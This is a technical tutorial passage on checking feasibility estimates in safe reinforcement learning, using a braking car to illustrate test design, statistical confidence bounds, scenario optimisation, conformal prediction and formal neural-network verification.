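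At (4 m, 10 m/s), the weight of each action depends on how far the car will overshoot. The car will overshoot by at least 2.5 m after one step of coasting and by at least 1.5 m after one step of full braking. With weights proportional to exp(−overshoot/0.5 m), full braking gets about 7.4 times the weight of coasting.

The feasibility estimate must also rely on recorded actions, as in the second network of Jiang and colleagues. The estimated feasible set then includes only states that those actions can keep safe. If no driver in the data ever braked harder than 5 m/s², the estimated boundary at 10 m/s is 10.5 m, so a car at 8 m counts as infeasible. The policy still brakes as hard as the data allow, because that gives the smallest overshoot, but it doesn't learn that full braking would have prevented the collision.

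### Choosing a method

The choice depends mainly on whether a reliable feasibility estimate exists before training and whether violations are acceptable during learning. The guarantees in the table hold for exact calculations and don't automatically carry over to neural networks.

| Method | What it needs | What it guarantees | In an infeasible state |
|---|---|---|---|
| One multiplier per state | Costs and violations to learn from | With convexity and a finite optimal multiplier, the augmented version converges to an optimal policy | The multiplier grows until only cost counts |
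| Reachability constraint | A graded h and deterministic dynamics | The best policy for its objective stays safe from feasible starts | Minimises the worst violation, but may not return to safety |
| Iterative reachability estimation | Violations to learn from and carefully ordered learning speeds | Convergence to a locally optimal policy, also under random dynamics | Minimises the sum of violations and returns to safety if possible, for γ close to 1 |
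| Feasible policy iteration | Deterministic dynamics, and violations to learn from in the neural version | With finitely many states and actions, the feasible set never shrinks and reaches the true one | Minimises F |
| Training under a safety filter | A perfect filter and feasible starting states | No violations during training, and no loss of reward compared with the best safe policy | Outside the theorem; a backup policy usually takes over |
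| Weighted imitation | Recordings that include good safe actions | No general guarantee of safety | Copies the recorded actions with the smallest expected violation |

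## Checking a feasibility estimate

In a deterministic system, a state is feasible if a single run from it stays safe forever, or stays safe until it reaches a state already known to be feasible. Failed runs don't prove that a state is infeasible, however many there are, because the policies may have been poor.

Proving a state infeasible requires showing that every possible sequence of actions fails. The backward recursion can do this for small systems. For larger ones, an engineer can sometimes use a model that deliberately overstates what the system can do. Suppose the car's exact braking strength is unknown but cannot exceed 12 m/s². A car with brakes that strong needs 4.68 m to stop from 10 m/s, so the real car can't stop within 4 m at that speed. With 5 m available, the test is inconclusive because the stronger car could stop but the real one might not.

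When the dynamics are random, one safe run doesn't prove that a state is feasible either. In the earlier example with failing brakes, a car at (5.5 m, 10 m/s) stops in about 90 percent of runs, so one safe run is weak evidence about the risk.

### Learning when only successes are certain

*Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (Yu et al., 2026) presents a training method based on this asymmetry. The goal is a policy that is safe from as many starting conditions as possible, where a condition can include the road surface as well as the initial state. If the learner samples all conditions evenly, it gets too little practice on rare, difficult ones. If it always trains on the worst condition, that condition may be infeasible, in which case every policy has the same worst result and training has no basis for choosing between them.

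Their method, Feasibility-Guided Exploration (FGE), stores every starting condition from which any policy has stayed safe during training. A classifier then learns from a mixture of these stored successes and the results of recent runs. Its ideal output for a condition x is

q(x) = [αD(x) + (1 − α)s(x)ρ(x)] / [αD(x) + (1 − α)ρ(x)]

where D(x) is how common x is among the stored successes, ρ(x) is how common it is in recent runs, and s(x) is the probability that the current policy stays safe from x. The constant α sets the share of stored successes in the mixture. FGE classifies x as feasible if q(x) is at least 0.5.

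Suppose an earlier policy once stopped the car from (6 m, 10 m/s), but the current policy always crashes from there. A classifier trained only on recent runs would output 0. If α = 0.5 and the state is equally common in both sources, FGE's classifier outputs 0.5, so the state still counts as feasible. For (4 m, 10 m/s), neither source contains a success, so FGE's classifier outputs 0.

The ideal classifier therefore never accepts an infeasible condition. A neural network can still do so, because it generalises between similar conditions. And a feasible condition that no policy has solved yet gets the same output as an infeasible one, so the learner has to keep trying conditions that look hopeless. FGE chooses its training runs as follows:

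- 88 percent start from conditions that the classifier currently considers infeasible. Any success joins the stored set.
- 10 percent rehearse conditions that some policy has solved but that the current policy was predicted to handle badly.
- 2 percent come from the original distribution of starting conditions.

So and colleagues compared FGE with eight other ways of choosing starting conditions on five tasks, including a hopping robot and a 36-variable simulation of two aircraft in formation. FGE had the highest overall safety rate, and on difficult conditions it covered over 50 percent more than the best existing method. In the hopping task, the robot could start above a gap between two platforms, where it needed a recovery manoeuvre to avoid falling through. Once FGE had solved the other starting positions, it started about a third of its runs above the gap and learned to recover. A comparison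 method that favours starts where several value estimates disagree did not learn to recover.

In a driving task, coverage fell sharply without the exploratory runs. Training became unstable without rehearsal, and the policy began to fail in conditions it had previously solved.

The researchers counted a condition as feasible if any tested method had made it safe in any training run, so the safety rates leave out feasible conditions that no method made safe. They also ended runs after 199 steps in the simplest task and 1,000 in the other four. A run that was still safe at that point proves feasibility only if no violation could have followed. The method assumes deterministic dynamics, since otherwise it could store a lucky run as proof of feasibility.

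### Designing the test

A check should start with a version of the problem small enough to solve on a grid. For a walking robot, this might be a simplified model with only height and vertical speed. *ConDR* (Givens, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) used a grid with 81 points per variable to check a learned function for two aircraft, with three variables describing their relative position and heading. If a learning method gets the small problem wrong, there is little reason to trust it on the full one. The grid should also be checked by halving its spacing, which should barely move the boundary between feasible and infeasible states.

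On the full system, the tester has to choose where to start the runs. For the braking car at 10 m/s, discounting with γ = 0.99 puts the estimated boundary at 5.28 m instead of 5.5 m. If the tester draws starting distances evenly from those the estimate classifies as feasible, up to 100 m, only 0.23 percent are actually infeasible, and 300 runs miss the error about half the time. Within 1 m of the estimated boundary, 22 percent of the accepted distances are infeasible, and ten runs there have a 92 percent chance of finding at least one.

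Tests near the boundary find errors efficiently but overstate how often they occur in normal use. The tester should therefore draw a second sample from ordinary operation, with the policy and filter that the system will use, and report the two samples separately.

A check should also report the rates of the two types of error separately. Suppose the car's true boundary is 5.5 m, and one estimate puts it at 5.0 m and another at 6.0 m. Both classify 97.5 percent of distances from 0 to 20 m correctly. But the first accepts some states from which a collision is certain, while the second only makes the car stop half a metre early.

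In most systems the tester doesn't know which states are truly feasible and has to rely on test runs. For a deterministic system, long enough runs give a bound on each rate:

- Among states that the estimate accepts, the share of failed runs is an upper bound on the share that is infeasible. Every infeasible state fails, but some feasible ones may fail because of a poor policy.
- Among states that the estimate rejects, the share of safe runs is a lower bound on the share that is feasible. Every safe run proves an error, but some errors stay hidden because no tested policy succeeded.

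Running a backup policy or a planner from the failed states can tighten the first bound, and running either one from the rejected states can tighten the second.

Published error rates need careful reading because their names and denominators vary. Givens and colleagues call an infeasible state classified as feasible a false negative, while So and colleagues call it a false positive. With the 5.0 m boundary, the wrongly accepted distances make up 3.3 percent of the accepted distances up to 20 m but 9.1 percent of the infeasible distances.

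Each run has to last longer than the violation horizon H*, and often much longer, because H* is measured only from when the system enters an infeasible state. A car that never brakes takes 101 steps to hit an obstacle 100 m away at 10 m/s, so it would pass a 50-step test even though H* is only ten steps at that speed. The simplest rule is to end a run only when it violates the constraint or reaches a state known to be feasible, such as standing still. If there is no such state, the tester can keep doubling the length of the runs until the number of failures stops rising. This can still miss very slow failures, such as a battery running out.

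Average episode cost is a poor substitute for these tests because it can hide both errors. If a false-feasible error causes two crashes in 100 episodes, the average cost is 0.02, which may be within the budget. A false-infeasible error adds no cost. A car using the barrier that required 50 m of distance at 10 m/s would have an average cost of zero, and so would a car that never moved. The average can also be high when the estimate is right, because it includes crashes from infeasible starting states.

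### How much a number of safe runs proves

If the true violation rate is p, the chance of no violations in N independent runs is (1 − p)ᴺ. For 300 runs, this chance is 5 percent when p is 0.99 percent. A tester who sees no violations in 300 runs can therefore be 95 percent confident that the rate is at most about 1 percent. Lowering the bound to 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 runs without a violation, and lowering it to 0.01 percent takes about 30,000.

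If some runs fail, the upper bound ε is the value that solves

Σ C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ = β, summed from i = 0 to k

where k is the number of violations, C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i runs out of N, and 1 − β is the confidence. One violation in 300 runs raises the bound to 1.6 percent, and three raise it to 2.6 percent.

The runs must be independent, so 300 consecutive steps of one drive do not count as 300 runs. The tester also has to fix the estimate before drawing the sample. An estimate with a true violation rate of 1 percent passes a 300-run test about 5 percent of the time. If a designer makes an ineffective change after each failed test and retests with new runs, the chance of passing within ten attempts is about 40 percent.

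The bound holds only for the distribution that the tester sampled. A policy that earns more reward by braking late tends towards states near the boundary, where the estimate is wrong. With the boundary at 5.28 m, only 0.23 percent of accepted states were infeasible when states were drawn evenly. But a car that coasts towards the obstacle until the estimate rejects the next coasting step, and then brakes fully until it stops, starts braking between 5.28 m and 6.28 m from the obstacle. If the starting distances are spread evenly, it collides in 22 percent of runs.

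### Guarantees from sampled simulations

More elaborate statistical methods can also help choose the feasible set. Scenario optimisation picks a value, such as the threshold on F, that satisfies a condition in all or nearly all sampled cases, then bounds the probability that a new case violates the condition. Split conformal prediction ranks the errors on a separate calibration sample and sets a threshold above most of them.

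Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, proved that scenario optimisation and conformal prediction give the same guarantee for a learned feasible set. Both methods start by sampling N states from the set, simulating the learned policy from each, and counting the failures, k. Scenario optimisation then gives the formula above for ε. Conformal prediction gives a beta distribution, with parameters N − k and k + 1, for the fraction of the set that is safe, and the same bound follows from it.

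One test of this method used three simulated cars that had to avoid each other, a system with nine state variables. In one set, 731 of 3,684,118 sampled states led to a collision within the time limit. With 90 percent confidence, at least 99.979 percent of the set was safe.

An earlier version of the method accepted a set only if it contained no sampled failures, so a few network errors could make it discard a large region. Allowing some failures lowered the guaranteed safe share from 99.999 to 99.974 percent but enlarged the set by about 45 percent. Lin and Bansal also retrained the network on the simulated outcomes, giving far more weight to errors that overstated a state's safety. On a six-variable rocket landing problem with no-go zones, the method found no usable region at the required 99.99 percent safety with the original network, but recovered a sizeable one after retraining.

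*From Global to Local* (Smith, Deglurkar and colleagues, 2026) adds checks while the system is running. The method first computes a cautious region in which the learned policy is probably safe. When the system is outside that region, the method draws a ball around the nearest point on the region's boundary and simulates the policy from 158 random states inside the ball. If any run fails, the method shrinks the ball to exclude the failures and repeats the test with new states. If neither check succeeds, a planner takes over and tries to steer the system back to a certified region.

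In a simulated race between two drones, with 12 state variables, the method succeeded more often over 500 starting conditions than the controllers it was compared with. Its formal guarantee, a failure risk of at most 10 percent with 99.9 percent confidence, is much weaker than Lin and Bansal's. The researchers chose 10 percent because a lower risk would have required too many simulations during flight. They used a general formula that called for 158 runs, which is more than necessary, since 66 runs without a failure would give the same guarantee for a ball fixed in advance. Even with 158 runs, each control step took an average of 126 milliseconds to compute, longer than the 100 milliseconds available.

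Smith and colleagues point out that their bounds apply to the states drawn for verification, not to the states the drone visits in flight. They also leave a guarantee for the whole procedure of shrinking and retesting to future work. *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (2026) compares scenario optimisation and conformal prediction with the holdout method, which tests a finished estimate on fresh samples. The 300-run test uses the holdout method.

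The number of runs in these formulas doesn't depend on the number of state variables, which makes sampling attractive for large systems. But the examples above have 6 to 12 variables, while Ganai and colleagues list a learned reachability method tested with 112 variables, including lidar readings. A larger state space is also more likely to contain a small dangerous region that an evenly drawn sample never hits.

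### Proofs that cover every state

Formal verification removes the dependence on a sample. The verifier tries to prove two conditions for every state in a region, where f_b(x) is the next state under a fixed backup policy:

- If F(x) ≤ 0, then h(x) ≤ 0.
- If F(x) ≤ 0, then F(f_b(x)) ≤ 0.

Together, the conditions describe a control invariant set that satisfies the constraint, so every state in it is feasible. Like the set from a hand-written certificate, it may be much smaller than the true feasible set.

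These conditions involve only one step, so checking them can reveal an error without a long simulation. For example, the continuous stopping-distance formula gives F = v²/20 − d, with full braking as the backup policy. At (1.8 m, 6 m/s), F is exactly 0. One step later the car is at (1.2 m, 5 m/s), where F is 0.05, so the second condition fails. In the stepwise model, F rises by 0.05 at every step of full braking, so the condition fails all along the boundary. Adding v/20 to the formula removes the rise and gives the exact feasible set.

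A neural network's estimate is hard to check because it covers infinitely many states. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) describes a general tool that computes guaranteed upper and lower bounds on a function over a whole region of states. If the bounds prove the condition being checked, the region needs no further work. Otherwise, the tool splits the region and tries again on the parts. *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)* (2025) uses a solver for logical formulas to prove that a learned value function satisfies the Hamilton-Jacobi equation to within a chosen error. If the solver finds a counterexample, the network trains on it and the solver tries the proof again. The proven error bound then gives one set guaranteed to contain the true reachable set and another guaranteed to lie inside it.

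Such proofs take a lot of computation, so a common procedure first searches for counterexamples by following the network's gradients. Clement, Pierro and colleagues (2026) note in *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* that this search explores only small neighbourhoods and can miss violations elsewhere. The slow verifier then runs too early and finds the missed violations, and the network needs more training. Their method instead uses randomised decision trees to map the regions where either condition fails, up to a chosen share of their total volume. It draws training examples from all of these regions and runs the verifier only after several rounds without a new counterexample.

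This made certification faster on four benchmark systems and a small racing car, and it generally produced larger verified sets. Clement and colleagues then used the verified function as a safety filter on a physical car, which completed its tests on a new track without violating a constraint. Those tests are experimental evidence separate from the proof, which covers a neural-network model of the car under the backup policy. The proof would apply to the real car only if the model were exact at every state in the set, which no learned model can be expected to achieve.

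Ordinary training penalises a network equally for overestimating and underestimating F, but only underestimates are dangerous. Givens and colleagues developed Conservative DeepReach, a training method that mainly penalises underestimates and is designed to leave a safety margin ε. They prove that the exact solution of this modified problem is never below the true F and exceeds it by at most ε times the time horizon. If h is in metres, ε is 0.2 m/s and the horizon is one second, the solution overestimates F by at most 0.2 m. The margin also compensates for model errors up to a limit set by ε.

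A trained network only approximates that solution. If its remaining error in the Hamilton-Jacobi equation were known to be below δ everywhere, shifting the boundary by δ times the horizon would restore the guarantee. But a finite sample gives only a probabilistic estimate of δ. In tests on systems with 3, 6, 9 and 13 variables, the method had the lowest false-feasible rates and the fewest collisions of the three compared, but the filter intervened slightly more often.

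### From symptoms to causes

When a check fails, the fault may lie in the policy or in the constraint it was trained on. Yang and colleagues use the braking task to distinguish the two. After 50 training steps, a policy broke its reachability constraint one step into the run, well before the car reached the obstacle. After 10,000 training steps, the problem had largely disappeared, so the cause was insufficient training. More training would not have helped if the constraint had looked too few steps ahead. Recording when F first becomes positive, as well as when the violation occurs, shows where in the run the mistake happened.

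A policy's feasible set normally starts small and grows during training. If the estimated set shrinks, the policy may have lost states it could keep safe, or the learner may be correcting states it had wrongly marked as feasible. Only the first is cause for concern. Retesting a fixed list of previously solved states distinguishes the two cases.

| Symptom | Likely causes | What to check |
|---|---|---|
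| No admissible action found | The start was infeasible, the constraint looks too few steps ahead, or the policy needs more training | Go back along the run to the last state from which a backup policy succeeds; train longer and see whether the problem remains |
| The filter intervenes constantly | The estimate is too cautious, the backup policy is weak, or the task policy trained without the filter | Run other policies from rejected states in simulation; every safe run proves a false-infeasible error |
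| Violations cluster at high speed | A fixed margin, a short horizon or a strong discount is hiding distant violations, or the data contain few fast runs | Plot the estimated boundary against speed and compare it with a grid solution |
| The feasible set shrinks during training | Errors in F are steering the policy into infeasible states, rare states are being forgotten, or the data now contain too few violations | Retest previously solved states and add the lost ones to the training runs |
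| Good results in simulation, poor results on the real system | The model is wrong about actuator strength, delay or friction, or real operation visits states that the test did not sample | Compare predicted and measured motion in a safe manoeuvre, such as full braking far from any obstacle; then repeat the test with the measured values and real starting states |
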